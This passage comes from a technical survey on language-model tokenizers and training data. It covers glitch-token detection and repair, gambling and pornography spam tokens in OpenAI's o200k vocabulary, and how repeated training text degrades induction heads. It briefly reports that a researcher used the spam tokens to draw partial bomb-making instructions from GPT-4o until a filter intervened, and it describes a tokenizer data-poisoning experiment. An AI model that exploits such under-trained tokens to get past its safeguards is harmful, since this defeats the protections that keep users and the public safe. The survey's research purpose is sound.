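The ranking depends on how developers trained the model, which they often don't document well. The first version of OLMo was trained without weight decay, so the input norms were of little use, and Land and Bartolo had to rely on output embeddings. For models with tied embeddings, someone has to pick the unused reference tokens by hand. The method also covers only vocabularies built with byte-pair encoding.

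Testing tokens with prompts also gives some wrong results. Some special tokens, such as one that marks the start of a text, appear in training only as input. The model handles them well but never learns to produce them, so they fail the test. A model with a strong preference for English may translate a foreign word instead of repeating it. Other tokens pass because a long series of identical examples makes repetition unusually easy, but they still cause errors in ordinary use.

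Outsiders can't run these checks on models whose weights are private. Land and Bartolo instead guessed which tokens were likely to be under-trained and asked each model to reformat a Python list of "passwords" containing them without changing any. Claude 2.1 failed on some long fragments from Anthropic's published tokenizer, but the Claude 3 models did not. OpenAI's models before GPT-4o mishandled many of the tokens that were under-trained in open models with the same vocabulary. Mistral's "medium" model could not repeat strings that are typically under-trained in Llama 2, which supported earlier signs that Mistral had built it from a Llama 2 model.

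### Later detectors

*Glitch Tokens in Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) introduced GlitchHunter to find glitch tokens that this ranking misses. The method relies on the observation that glitch tokens tend to sit close together. It links each token to its 50 nearest neighbours in the embedding table, divides the resulting network into clusters, and tests a sample of 5% from each. It keeps only the clusters where it finds glitch tokens and repeats the process until nothing changes. On eight open models, 99% of the tokens GlitchHunter reported were glitch tokens, and it found 63% of all glitch tokens. It took 41 to 124 minutes per model, compared with 237 to 644 minutes for testing every token.

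*GlitchProber* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2024) detects glitch tokens from a model's activations instead of its embeddings. The paper found that glitch tokens produce unusual attention weights and feed-forward values, mostly in later layers. The tool prompts the model to repeat a random 10% of the vocabulary, trains a simple classifier to separate the failures from the successes by their activations, and applies it to the remaining tokens. It found 64% of the glitch tokens in five models and took about an hour and a half per model, compared with almost 27 hours for testing every token. It was guaranteed to report no false positives, because it tests each flagged token with the same task that defines a glitch token.

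Wu, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *GlitchMiner*, search for tokens that leave the model uncertain what to write when it tries to repeat them. They measure uncertainty by entropy:

H(t) = −Σ P(v) log P(v)

Here P(v) is the probability of each possible next token v when the model tries to repeat token t. The entropy is zero if the model is certain and grows as the probability spreads over more tokens. To avoid running the model on the whole vocabulary, GlitchMiner starts from one token t₀ and uses the gradient to estimate the entropy of its 32 nearest neighbours:

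H(t) ≈ H(t₀) + ∇H(t₀) · (e − e₀)

Here e and e₀ are the embeddings of the two tokens. The estimate is accurate only over short distances, so the search stays among neighbours. It tests the eight most promising tokens, moves to the one with the highest actual entropy, and continues from there.

Wu and colleagues compared three methods on ten models by counting the real glitch tokens among the first 1,000 each method proposed. GlitchMiner found 612 on average, Land and Bartolo's simpler ranking 554, and GlitchHunter 41. Most of GlitchMiner's lead comes from a few models. On Llama 2 it found 319 and the simpler ranking found 100, but on the Qwen and Phi models the two found almost the same number, and on Llama 3.1 the simpler ranking found more, 664 to 568. Ranking tokens by norm takes one pass over the embedding table and doesn't require running the model, so it remains a sensible first check.

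GlitchHunter's 41 out of 1,000 is hard to square with the 99% accuracy that its developers reported. Zhang and colleagues also measured it, and found that it caught 27% of glitch tokens rather than 63%. A large part of the disagreement comes from what each group counts as a glitch token, as the results for the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 show:

| Researchers | A token counts if the model … | Number found |
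|---|---|---|
| Land and Bartolo | gives it a probability below 1% in all three prompts | 20 (top 2% tested) |
| Wu and colleagues | fails to repeat it in three different prompts | 532 (first 2,000 proposals) |
| Li and colleagues | fails to repeat it, spell it or count its characters | About 2,300 |
| Zhang and colleagues | fails one plain request to repeat it | 6,425 |

The 20 tokens come from the original model and the other figures from its chat version, but that difference can hardly explain a 300-fold gap. The wording of the prompt matters a great deal. Li and colleagues showed the model worked examples and wrote the start of its answer, and they found far fewer failures than Zhang and colleagues, even though their definition of a glitch token includes two additional tasks. It is unlikely that a fifth of Llama 2's small vocabulary is under-trained, so many of the 6,425 failures are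 probably ordinary slips, such as dropping the space in front of a word. Land and Bartolo saw such slips often and designed their prompts to tolerate them.

### Repair without retraining

A developer who finds glitch tokens after training can try to repair them by fine-tuning, but this can do more harm than the tokens do. When Zhang and colleagues trained Llama 2 on 3,000 examples of repeating strings, its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 45% to 23%, slightly below chance. Their own tool instead changes activations while the model runs, boosting feed-forward units that are active for nearly all normal tokens and damping those that normal tokens never activate. This repaired half of the glitch tokens on average and lowered the MMLU score to 42%.

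*GlitchPatch* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) changes how the text is split into tokens, without changing the model. For example, the tokenizer turns "fortawesome", the name of an icon library, into a single glitch token, and the model describes a game about building forts. With a space in the middle, the text becomes two normal tokens, and the model answers correctly. A model can often interpret a word correctly from smaller tokens, so splitting the glitch token might be enough to fix the error.

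Tang and colleagues first tried deleting the merge rules that create glitch tokens, so that the tokenizer would stop one step earlier. This fixed 37% of them in Llama 3.1 8B and 41% in Qwen3.8 27B, but it also broke 10% and 6% of the normal tokens, and both models ended up with more glitch tokens than before. This happened because some glitch tokens are intermediate steps in building useful words. Without the rule for "rastructure", for instance, the tokenizer can no longer build "Infrastructure".

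GlitchPatch therefore lets the tokenizer finish and then replaces only the glitch tokens in its output. For each one, it looks for sequences of normal tokens that spell exactly the same text. It ranks the sequences by how reliably the model handles their parts and tries up to eight of them in full prompts. It then checks the best one on four new prompts, and if any of them fails, it keeps the original token. It stores the replacements in a lookup table, so users see almost no delay.

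On ten models, GlitchPatch repaired 85% of the glitch tokens. The best method that changes the model's internals repaired 71%, and GlitchProber repaired 25% in this comparison, half of what its developers had reported. GlitchPatch leaves inputs without glitch tokens unchanged, so it can't make the model worse at handling normal tokens in them. In tests on 2,000 glitch tokens from each of five models, GlitchPatch raised accuracy from 45% to 68% on practical tasks like copying text and completing code.

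Tang and colleagues call a token a glitch token if the model fails to repeat it, spell it or count its characters. This definition covers 12% to 20% of each vocabulary. Language models are known to be poor at counting letters, but GlitchPatch does not seem to be mostly repairing that weakness, because it still repairs 82% of glitch tokens when they count only failures to repeat. It can't help with tokens that have no alternative spelling in the vocabulary, such as single bytes, which make up 5% of Qwen3.8's glitch tokens. Developers also have to rebuild the table whenever they change the model, which takes 20 minutes to about two hours on eight A100 chips.

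### Designing a better vocabulary

A patch restores the right answer but leaves the useless entry in the vocabulary, taking a slot where a more common word could have saved computation. Developers can instead remove such entries if they do so in the right order. *Teaching Old Tokenizers New Words* (2025) explains that an intermediate token is often rarer than the full word built from it, so deleting the rarest tokens first can make full words unreachable. Deleting the tokens with the highest ID numbers is no safer, because in some vocabularies, including Llama 3.2's, the numbers don't always follow the order of the merges. The paper instead removes only "leaves", which are tokens that aren't used to build any longer token. Once a leaf is gone, the pieces it was made of may become leaves.

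Another approach is to keep bad tokens out of the vocabulary. After tracing under-trained tokens in StarCoder2 to single files, Land and Bartolo suggested limiting how much any one document can contribute to the count for a merge. *From Where Words Come* (2026) tests related rules for code tokenizers, based on the repositories and languages that a token comes from. Rules that accept tokens from a single repository or language leave variable names among the under-trained tokens. With stricter rules, most of the under-trained tokens that remain are intermediate fragments. The paper also removes tokens from the vocabulary, starting with those whose embeddings look most under-trained. Removing the first several thousand doesn't make the tokenized text any longer, because the tokenizer hardly uses them.

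At least one developer has used Land and Bartolo's check to choose between vocabularies. In *MUTANT*, Rana, Menezes and colleagues (2025) describe a tokenizer for Indian languages from the company Krutrim AI. The first 90% of its vocabulary consists of words and parts of words, and the last 10% may include whole phrases such as "in the morning". For comparison, they built a conventional tokenizer from the same text that kept adding parts of words until the vocabulary was full, and trained a model with about a billion parameters on each. They had added dummy tokens that never occur in the training data, which gave them a reliable reference vector. Far fewer tokens lay close to it in the model with phrases. By the last 10%, a conventional tokenizer has already used up the common words and adds rare fragments, while common phrases are still plentiful.

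## Chinese spam phrases in OpenAI's vocabulary

On May 13, 2024, OpenAI released GPT-4o with a new vocabulary, o200k, of about 200,000 tokens, twice as many as GPT-4's. Hundreds of its Chinese tokens are phrases advertising gambling and pornography sites. OpenAI kept this vocabulary for later models, including GPT-5 and the two gpt-oss models, whose weights it published in August 2025.

The larger vocabulary reduced the number of tokens needed to encode languages other than English. Yesilyurt (2026) ran the same short texts through OpenAI's successive tokenizers in *Reverse-Engineering the OpenAI's GPT-5 Tokenizer*. A Chinese sample took 56 tokens with GPT-2's tokenizer, 29 with GPT-4's and 18 with o200k, while an English sample took 20 with all three.

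### The 100 longest Chinese tokens

Tianle Cai, a PhD student at Princeton, found the spam without using the model. The day after the release, he picked out the 100 longest Chinese tokens from the public list. According to MIT Technology Review's *GPT-4o’s Chinese token-training data is polluted by spam and porn websites* (2024), only three were common in everyday conversation. The longest was an advertisement for free adult videos. The magazine's follow-up article, which Language Log's *OpenAI's Chinese problem* (2024) quotes, reported that more than 90 came from spam websites. Most of them resembled "Beijing race car betting" and "China welfare lottery every day". The few exceptions included "socialism with Chinese characteristics".

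A list of the longest tokens exaggerates the amount of spam, so it doesn't support Language Log's claim that such phrases made up 90% of the language used to train the model. Byte-pair encoding creates a long token only if the same string occurs over and over, and ordinary writers vary their wording. Readers pointed out in the comments that spammers repeat long phrases and that the text used to build a tokenizer is not the text used to train the model.

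Chinese makes this worse because it is written without spaces between words. The tokenizer doesn't merge across spaces, so an English token is at most one word long, but an entire Chinese slogan can become one token. Thai is also written without spaces between words, and o200k has a single token for the Thai phrase "today's football analysis".

Much of the spam probably came from pages unrelated to gambling or pornography. Spammers insert advertisements into other people's websites so that search engines will index them. MIT Technology Review cites a search page on the US National Institutes of Health website that listed a Chinese adult site. The adult site's name also appears in at least five of GPT-4o's tokens. Deedy Das, an investor who used to work on Google Search, told the magazine that such spam is a known problem and not hard to filter. He thought OpenAI hadn't done this filtering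 for Chinese. OpenAI did not respond to the magazine's questions.

### Polluted tokens in nine vocabularies

Zhang, Wang and colleagues counted the spam more systematically in *Speculating LLMs' Chinese Training Data Pollution from Their Tokens* (2025). They call a Chinese token polluted if its content is "undesirable, uncommon, or useless" by the standards of mainstream Chinese, and sort the polluted tokens into five categories: adult content, gambling, unofficial game servers, video sites and anomalous phrases. Twelve native speakers labelled GPT-4o's tokens by hand. They often had to search the web because many phrases look innocent. For example, a token that literally means "green grass" is the name of a pornographic app.

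Of 3,920 tokens with at least two Chinese characters, 912 (23%) were polluted. Among tokens with three or more characters, the share was 47%. The paper's abstract applies the 23% figure to longer tokens and attributes all of it to pornography and gambling, but its detailed counts don't support this.

Zhang and colleagues then fine-tuned GLM-4-32B, an open Chinese model, on these labels to check other vocabularies. The detector receives each token along with its top ten Google results. They examined nine vocabularies, which are used by 23 models. The counts below cover tokens with three or more Chinese characters.

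| Vocabulary | Polluted tokens | Share of long Chinese tokens |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, o1, o3, GPT-4.1, GPT-4.5 | 773 | 46.6% |
| BLOOM | 118 | 1.7% |
| Qwen2 to Qwen3 | 48 | 1.0% |
| GLM4 | 19 | 0.25% |
| DeepSeek-V3 and R1 | 17 | 0.17% |
| Llama 3 | 6 | 5.8% |
| MiniCPM | 6 | 5.8% |
| Gemma 1 and 2 | 1 | 0.08% |
| GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 | 0 | 0% |

The detector applies the label broadly. It flagged "sexual disease" and "play game" in DeepSeek's vocabulary, and the video game "League of Legends" and a recipe line about heating vegetable oil in GLM4's. OpenAI's lead would probably be larger under a stricter definition, since 678 of its 773 flagged tokens are adult or gambling phrases. The shares for Llama 3 and MiniCPM look high only because those vocabularies have about 100 long Chinese tokens each.

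The spam takes up little space. In the larger gpt-oss model, the embeddings of 912 tokens account for about 5 million of 117 billion parameters. The bigger problem is that the models handle these tokens badly. When Zhang and colleagues asked GPT-4o to repeat Chinese tokens, it succeeded with 96% of the normal ones but only 54% of the polluted ones. It could explain the meaning of 88% of the normal tokens and 44% of the polluted ones. GPT-4.1, released almost a year later, did about as badly. The phrases themselves are not hard to copy, since GPT-4 Turbo, whose older vocabulary splits them into several smaller tokens, repeated all of them correctly.

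The tokens may also pose a safety risk. Zhengyang Geng, a PhD student at Carnegie Mellon University, told MIT Technology Review that he had used the tokens to get GPT-4o to start giving bomb-making instructions, although a separate filter stopped the answer before it was complete. He did not publish the tests.

### Long vectors where short ones were expected

The token list shows what was in the text used to build the tokenizer, but not whether the model was trained on the same spam. If OpenAI had filtered the phrases out before training the model, their tokens should have been under-trained, and in many models under-trained tokens have unusually short input embeddings. Nobody outside OpenAI could check this until the company released gpt-oss.

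OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes the training data only as trillions of tokens of text "with a focus on STEM, coding, and general knowledge". It describes the vocabulary more precisely, as o200k extended with tokens for a new chat format. According to *tiktoken 3.2.0* (2026), an independent version of OpenAI's tokenizer software, the two vocabularies have the same merges and differ only in their special tokens. Findings about ordinary tokens in gpt-oss can therefore help identify suspicious tokens in GPT-5, whose weights are private.

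In September 2025, an independent researcher plotted the norms of all the embeddings in gpt-oss. About 936 tokens formed a separate group with norms near 2. Nearly all were placeholders OpenAI had reserved for future use. The rest were 13 single bytes, 11 of which never occur in valid text, and one five-byte sequence that may be two Chinese characters stored in different encodings.

The spam phrases were not in this group, so a search for short embeddings would have found the placeholders and missed the spam. Many of the spam phrases had some of the highest norms of any tokens outside English. "Only fine things here", a slogan of adult sites, had a norm of 212, and the name of a lottery site had 208. Words from small languages such as Abkhaz, a language of the Caucasus, were also near the top. The highest norms among English tokens were 247 for " accordingly" and 244 for " code".

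The researcher was puzzled because weight decay should have shrunk the spam vectors too if the phrases were unused. A commenter objected that this assumes that OpenAI applied weight decay to the embeddings and that the model has separate tables for input and output. The second assumption can be checked. OpenAI gives the total size of the embeddings as 1.16 billion parameters, with 201,088 vocabulary entries and 2,880 dimensions:

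2 × 201,088 × 2,880 ≈ 1.16 billion

There are two tables. The first assumption, that weight decay was applied to the embeddings, is less certain, because developers often exempt them and the model card does not mention it. If OpenAI exempted them, a norm of 2 is the length the vectors started with, and the researcher's suggestion of using this group to estimate the number of training steps would no longer work.

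Even without weight decay, something must have lengthened the spam vectors. Unless OpenAI gave these tokens unusual starting values or copied them from an earlier model, the high norms suggest that gpt-oss processed the spam phrases during training.

It is still unclear why the vectors for these phrases grew longer than those of most ordinary words. The phrases may have been more common in the training data than expected. Adam also scales each weight's updates separately, so even a rare token's vector can grow long. The long vectors point in more similar directions than average, which would be consistent with training having pushed them the same way. But many things affect a vector's length, and nobody has tested these explanations by retraining a model or tracking the vectors during training.

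### Which phrases the models recognise

If a model correctly translates a spam phrase that is a single token, it must have learned the meaning from text containing that token, so the translation is evidence about its training data. Researchers call this membership inference, and it is usually difficult with commercial models.

GPT-5 can sometimes tell roughly what such a token means without being able to repeat it. When the researcher asked it to repeat the Abkhaz word for "population", which is a single token, it answered with a word that apparently means "people" in Malayalam. It also identified a token advertising free adult videos as Chinese and related to watching something.

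The researcher then took about 50 Chinese tokens with the highest norms and asked five models to translate each one and name its language, four times per model. The models were GPT-5, its mini and nano versions, and both sizes of gpt-oss. As a control, the researcher asked Claude 4, which has a different vocabulary, and it answered correctly every time.

GPT-5 was right all four times for 18 of the 49 tokens in the published results. All five models were right every time for only two tokens, the name of a Chinese nationalist website about the military and a term for a type of adult film. No model was ever right for 11 tokens, including several lottery phrases.

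The researcher concluded that OpenAI had trained the models on the recognised phrases and probably not on the others. The first conclusion is fairly safe for tokens that a model translates every time. The second is weaker, because all of these tokens were chosen for their high norms, which suggest that gpt-oss had processed them at least occasionally. A model could be trained on a phrase many times in long runs of spam without learning what it means. Four attempts per model is also a small sample. One lottery phrase appears twice in the results, and GPT-5 translated it correctly two or three times in one row and never in the other.

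The recognised phrases tended to have more search hits on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Some GitHub projects contain spam, and others contain lists of phrases for websites to block. To test whether GitHub was a source of the phrases, the researcher ranked the tokens by number of hits and by number of correct answers. The Spearman correlation between the two rankings was 0.448, on a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship.

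This result is statistically significant but does not show that the phrases came from GitHub. A phrase common there is probably common on the rest of the web too, so the models could have learned it anywhere. Testing whether they learned the phrases from GitHub would require phrases that are common on GitHub but rare elsewhere, or the reverse. Cai had also posted his list of tokens on GitHub in May 2024, a month before gpt-oss's knowledge cutoff, so the models may have seen some phrases in discussions of the spam problem.

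### Estimating the amount of spam

Zhang and colleagues tried to work out how much spam was in GPT-4o's training data from the numbering of its tokens. The numbers follow the order of the merges, so a token with a low number was usually more common than one with a high number. They trained tokenizers on four public text collections, counted how often each token occurred, and fitted this relationship:

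F(i) = eᵃ × iᵇ

F(i) is the frequency of the token with ID number i, and a and b are fitted constants, with b negative. The formula gives a straight line on a logarithmic scale. They fitted one line through the middle of the data and two more near its upper and lower edges. When they used the lines fitted to one collection to predict another, more than 96% of the polluted tokens fell between the two outer lines for three of the collections, but only 60% to 69% did for the fourth, Dolma.

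They also tried the method on mC4, a public collection of web text in many languages, where they could check the result. They estimated that 3.13% of the Chinese text was polluted; the actual figure was 2.14%. The estimate was almost 50% too high, but close enough to show the scale of the problem.

One token in GPT-4o's vocabulary is the Chinese name of a Japanese adult-film actress. Three fragments of the name are also tokens and seem to occur only as parts of it. The formula implies that the name makes up 0.000085% of the Chinese text. Dividing this by the name's share of the text on web pages that mention it gives an estimate that such pages make up 0.5% of the Chinese text.

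They then ran a poisoning experiment, adding such pages to clean data. When pages mentioning the actress made up 0.5% of the mixture, a newly trained tokenizer gave her name the ID 181,497, close to its ID in GPT-4o's vocabulary, 185,946. The three fragments also got similar IDs. Larger or smaller amounts of spam gave clearly different results.

The experiment shows that a modest amount of spam is enough to produce these tokens. It supports the 0.5% estimate less strongly, because that figure is meant as a share of GPT-4o's Chinese data and the experiment's clean data was the Pile, a mostly English collection. The estimate also assumes that OpenAI's text resembled the public collections and that pages mentioning the actress were typical of those in a public web archive. Most importantly, it assumes that OpenAI trained GPT-4o on the same mixture of text it used for the tokenizer, which developers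 often don't do. Zhang and colleagues say they can't verify the figure.

Their claim that the actress's name appears about 2.6 times as often as a common Chinese word for "hello" is probably a mistake. The ID numbers for the two differ by less than 2%, so the formula gives almost the same frequency for both. The name has five characters and the greeting has two, so most of the 2.6-fold difference seems to come from measuring the amount of text instead of counting occurrences.

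### Still in use in 2026

OpenAI's models were still producing these phrases in 2026. In February, Ryan_Rosztoczy1 reported on OpenAI's forum, in *Chinese gambling characters in Codex CLI message and code output*, that the Codex coding agent had written lottery advertisements into messages and code. Other users saw the same thing with GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.2-Chat, usually when the model tried to call an external tool. In one case, the output continued until the user restarted the server. OpenAI's support staff asked for examples to investigate but did not give a cause in the discussion.

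A later thread, *5.4 API Chinese Characters shown in responses during tool calls*, describes the same failure in GPT-5.4. The quoted output includes a Thai phrase meaning "secretariat of the organization", which Yesilyurt lists as the longest o200k token, measured in bytes, that isn't just repeated characters. GPT-5.4 therefore almost certainly still uses o200k or something very close to it. A model with a different vocabulary could build the phrase from smaller tokens, but it would be a strange coincidence for the phrase to appear next to o200k's lottery phrases.

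There is no public sign of a cleaned replacement for o200k. The example code published with *tiktoken 0.14.0* (Jain, 2026), the August release of OpenAI's tokenizer software, still loads it. This is weak evidence of which vocabulary the company's newest models use, and OpenAI could have changed it without an announcement. Removing the spam from an existing model is harder than filtering it beforehand, because every vocabulary entry has its own row in the embedding tables.

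## Repeated training text and damage to copying heads

Repeated text can fill a tokenizer's vocabulary with spam if it appears in the data used to build the tokenizer. It can also make a model worse at predicting all kinds of text if the model is trained on it. In 2022, researchers at Anthropic found that a model with 800 million parameters performed only as well as a model half its size when repeats made up a tenth of its training text. They also found unusually heavy damage to induction heads, which are attention heads that copy from earlier text, and suggested that this damage was connected to the drop in performance.

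### A small sample, repeated many times

Hernandez, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data*, trained models whose sizes varied about a thousandfold on 100 billion tokens each. In the main experiment, 90% of the tokens came from text that appeared only once, and 10% came from a small random sample that appeared many times. The 10% share stayed fixed, so more repeats meant a smaller sample, such as 1% of the training text repeated 10 times or 0.01% repeated 1,000 times. They also tried repeated shares from 1% to 90%. The test text contained none of the repeated sample.

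The researchers measured the damage as a loss of effective model size. They trained control models of many sizes on unique text and checked which size had the same test loss as the damaged model. The 800-million-parameter model did worst when 0.1% of the data appeared about 100 times. Its effective size was then 400 million parameters according to the paper's abstract and close to 340 million according to the detailed results, or roughly half its actual size.

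This corresponds to a rise in loss per token from about 2.0 to 2.2, or in perplexity from about 7.4 to 9.0. A developer would normally have to double the model's size to undo this seemingly small increase. Leaving out the repeated 10% would have done much less harm.

### Why an intermediate number of repeats hurts most

Repeating text a few times did little damage, and so did repeating it a very large number of times. The most damaging range of repeats depended on the size of the model. With 1,220 repeats, models with 10 to 100 million parameters performed like models 0.55 times their size, while a model with a billion parameters performed like one 0.8 times its size. With 122 repeats, the damage was centred on models with about a billion parameters.

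Hernandez and colleagues fitted both edges of the harmful range, where the damage is half its maximum, with formulas of the form:

E = k × Nᵃ

E is the number of repeats and N is the number of parameters. The lower edge has k = 4.2 million and a = −0.56, and the upper edge has k = 51 million and a = −0.50. For 800 million parameters, this gives a range of roughly 40 to 1,800 repeats. At GPT-3's size of 175 billion parameters, the lower edge falls to about two repeats. The researchers warned that this extrapolation assumes 100 billion training tokens, far fewer than developers use for such models.

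The pattern is a form of double descent, in which test loss falls, rises and then falls again as a model gets larger or trains for longer. When 90% of the text was repeated, this happened within a single training run. At 50%, the rise flattened into a long plateau. The damage peaked when the loss on the repeated text approached zero, meaning that the model had memorised it. Hernandez and colleagues suggested that developers could watch for this as a warning sign.

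They explained the peak with some rough arithmetic. Suppose that the 800-million-parameter model memorises the repeated text perfectly, but becomes as bad as a 400-million-parameter model at predicting everything else. Its average training loss is then:

0.9 × 2.2 + 0.1 × 0 = 1.98

This is slightly lower than the 2.0 the model would get without memorising anything, so training can favour memorisation despite that drawback. With only a few repeats, the sample is too large to memorise and each passage appears too rarely. With thousands of repeats, the sample is so small that memorising it takes little of the model's capacity. Hernandez and colleagues suspected that the damage peaks in between, where the model can memorise the sample but needs much of its capacity to do so.

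A later measurement makes it possible to check this idea roughly. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, trained models on random strings, which can only be memorised, and found that they store about 3.6 bits per parameter. A model with 800 million parameters could therefore hold about 2.9 billion bits. A token with a loss of 2.0 takes about 2.9 bits to memorise, which gives these estimates:

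| Repeats | Tokens in the repeated sample | Share of the model's capacity |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 billion | 100% |
| 100 | 100 million | 10% |
| 1,000 | 10 million | 1% |
| 10,000 | 1 million | 0.1% |

The estimates fit the two ends of the pattern well. But at 100 repeats, where the damage was greatest, storing the sample would take only a tenth of the model's capacity, and that hardly explains why the model lost half its effective size. The explanation could still be partly right, because a model may store text less efficiently during ordinary training than in a test of its maximum capacity.

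A newer version of the experiment makes the capacity explanation harder to defend. In *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models*, Chudnovsky, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) trained six models of 34 to 344 million parameters and gave larger models proportionally more text, as developers now do. They again repeated a sample so that its copies made up 10% of the training tokens, and found the same peak. The largest model did worst at about 155 repeats. Its loss was only a few percent higher than without repetition, but a model trained on unique text could have matched it with 67% of the computation. At 155 repeats, the sample contained about 4.5 million tokens, and by the same estimate as before, memorising it would take less than 2% of the model's capacity.

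Chudnovsky and colleagues also reproduced the peak in linear regression, which has no attention heads or layers. Their regression can use only some of the variables that determine the right answer, so the missing ones act like noise. This noise partly cancels out across ten different examples but is identical in ten copies of one example, so the variance of its sum is 100 times that of a single example for the copies, compared with 10 times for the different examples. A moderately large sample copied a moderate number of times can therefore distort the whole fit. If a tiny sample is copied very many times, the regression fits it exactly and the unique examples determine the rest of the fit. This supports the idea that fitting repeated text makes a model fit other text worse, but the model doesn't need to run out of storage for that to happen.

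### How an induction head copies

An induction head continues a pattern that appeared earlier in the same text. Given the sequence A B C A, it makes B more likely to come next, because B followed A the last time. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, describe it as a circuit of two attention heads in different layers. The head in the earlier layer attends from each token to the one before it and adds that token's identity to the residual stream:

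| Position | Token | Information added by the earlier head |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | none |
| 2 | B | "the previous token was A" |
| 3 | C | "the previous token was B" |
| 4 | A | "the previous token was C" |

At position 4, the query of the induction head in the later layer matches keys that contain "the previous token was A". Position 2 has such a key, so the head attends there and raises the score of B. This works for any two tokens, including pairs that never occurred together in training. A standard one-layer model can't do this, because the induction head needs information that a head in an earlier layer has written.

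Induction heads both help and hurt a model's predictions in the first paragraph of *Harry Potter*. "Mrs" comes before "Dursley" twice, so a model with these heads predicts "Dursley" after the next "Mrs" too. When "Mrs Potter" first appears, the model predicts "Potter" less well than it did before the heads formed. Olsson and colleagues found that the heads form abruptly, after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training, and that the model's loss drops visibly in the same period.

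Hernandez and colleagues repeated the same documents at different points in training. This differs from the repetition that induction heads use, which occurs within one text. A model that has memorised a document can predict its next word without looking back at the earlier text.

### What repetition did to copying

Hernandez and colleagues measured copying by calculating a model's loss on that *Harry Potter* paragraph pasted 11 times in a row. To measure the heads themselves, they gave the model random tokens followed by the same tokens again. The prefix-matching score records how strongly a head attends to the token that followed the earlier occurrence. They then converted both results into effective model sizes. With 3% repeated text and the most harmful number of repeats, the results were:

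| Measure | Reduction in effective model size |
|---|---|
| Loss on ordinary test text | At most 1.15-fold |
| Prefix matching | 1.47-fold on average |
| Copying | Up to 3-fold |

Elsewhere the paper gives the reduction for prefix matching as twofold. Copying degraded more than overall performance at every share of repeated text, while prefix matching degraded more than overall performance only at lower shares, from about 3% to 20%.

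The damage was also visible in individual predictions. A normal model predicts a paragraph better each time it reappears. A two-layer model trained on 50% repeated text did not improve with further copies, even with a passage about a tenth as long, so length wasn't the problem. In another comparison of two-layer models, the second "Dursley" should have been easy to complete after "D" and "urs". The normal model gave the right ending a probability of 92%, and the model trained with repeats gave it 10%. For the same syllable in "unDursleyish", the probabilities were 68% and 0.4%.

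### Whether the damaged heads explain the loss

Copying and general performance got worse together in these measurements, but this doesn't show that one caused the other. Hernandez and colleagues called the damage to the heads only "a possible mechanism".

Some of the results suggest that damage to induction heads can't fully explain the harm from repeated training text. One-layer models, which have no induction heads, also showed double descent when trained on repeated text. In a two-layer model, the researchers measured how much each head contributed to the output, to see whether the induction head had become weaker or other heads were interfering with it. They found weak, inconclusive signs of both. Repetition also made the models worse at predicting Python code, which was outside their main training data. This damage was disproportionate mostly when repeated text made up 50% or 90% of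 the training data. Prefix matching did not suffer disproportionately at those levels, so repetition must have harmed other abilities as well.

Induction heads matter enough to explain part of the loss. *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (Şahin, Feucht and colleagues, 2025) trained a billion-parameter model while ignoring its errors on every token that an induction head could have predicted. These tokens made up 31.7% of the training text. After 5,000 steps, the model had a loss of 3.76 on held-out text, compared with 2.67 for a normally trained model. A control model that ignored the same number of randomly chosen tokens reached 2.70.

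The gap of about 1.1 is larger than what induction heads contribute. Copying was never the right answer on the tokens that still counted, so the model learned to avoid it, and several of its heads lowered the score of the matching token. But the damage Hernandez and colleagues found in their 800-million-parameter model was only about 0.2, so even a partial failure of copying could account for much of it.

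Fittschen, Messner and colleagues (2026), in *What Survives the Reset*, instead gave a model induction heads before training. They wrote the circuit by hand into the random starting weights of a 127-million-parameter model, using a few measurements from a trained model. After 30 million words of English, its median perplexity was 70.5, compared with 88.4 for an ordinary random start. Starting from inner layers trained on 100 million words gave 70.9, so the circuit accounted for the whole benefit of the trained layers. This is good evidence that induction heads lower the loss early in training. The advantage faded once the ordinary models had formed their own induction heads, so a delay in forming them would do little lasting harm.

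None of these studies transplanted healthy induction heads into a model damaged by repetition to see how much of its performance returns, which would be the most direct test. Without that test, the best reading is that repetition damages several abilities at once, and that poorer copying causes an unknown part of the higher loss.

It is also unclear how repetition damages the heads. Memorised text provides almost no training signal for copying, because the model's loss on it is already close to zero. This could matter, since the heads depend on the right training examples. In *Patterning* (2026), reducing the weight of tokens that follow the induction pattern almost entirely prevented the heads from forming. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) found that whether the heads form depends strongly on how often pairs of tokens recur and how reliably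 the second token follows the first. But memorised text made up only 10% of the training text in the main experiment, and the other 90% still contained plenty of ordinary repetition.

Repetition can also help these heads form. In *The emergence of sparse attention*, Zucchet, D'Angelo and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers to recall which token had been paired with another earlier in a sequence. Using certain tokens more often throughout training made the necessary induction head form up to twice as fast, and repeating the relevant token within a sequence made it form up to four times as fast. With too much repetition, the models learned shortcuts that failed on new sequences. The task is much simpler than language, but the results show that repetition doesn't always harm these heads.

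### Deduplication before and after 2022

Developers were already removing duplicate documents when Hernandez and colleagues at Anthropic published their results. Lee and colleagues had shown in 2021 that deduplication improves language models, and DeepMind had tested both exact and approximate deduplication for its Gopher model. No developer has publicly credited the Anthropic paper with a change to its pipeline. The paper's contribution was to show that a small amount of repeated text can do disproportionate harm, and to suggest a way to recognise the problem during training.

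Deduplication has other benefits that would justify it on their own. According to the literature review in *FictionalQA* (2025), repetition reliably makes it easier to extract memorised text from a model, which is a privacy risk. Careful deduplication reduces that risk and often improves performance. Major public collections such as FineWeb-Edu and Dolma are now aggressively deduplicated.

Pythia, a family of open models released in versions with and without deduplication, is an imperfect test of deduplication's benefit. *What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition* (2026) points out that the deduplicated collection has only about 207 billion tokens, while the developers trained both versions on about 300 billion. The deduplicated models therefore went through their data about 1.45 times, which brought some of the repetition back.

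Removing exact copies may also not be enough for larger models. Kazdan, Levi and colleagues (2026) found in *Scale Dependent Data Duplication* that as models get larger, documents with the same meaning but different wording affect training more like exact copies. *Memorization Sinks* (2025) proposes limiting the harm from memorised text instead, by giving each repeated sequence its own set of neurons during training so that memorised details collect there and not in the neurons that all sequences share.

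### Repeating text on purpose

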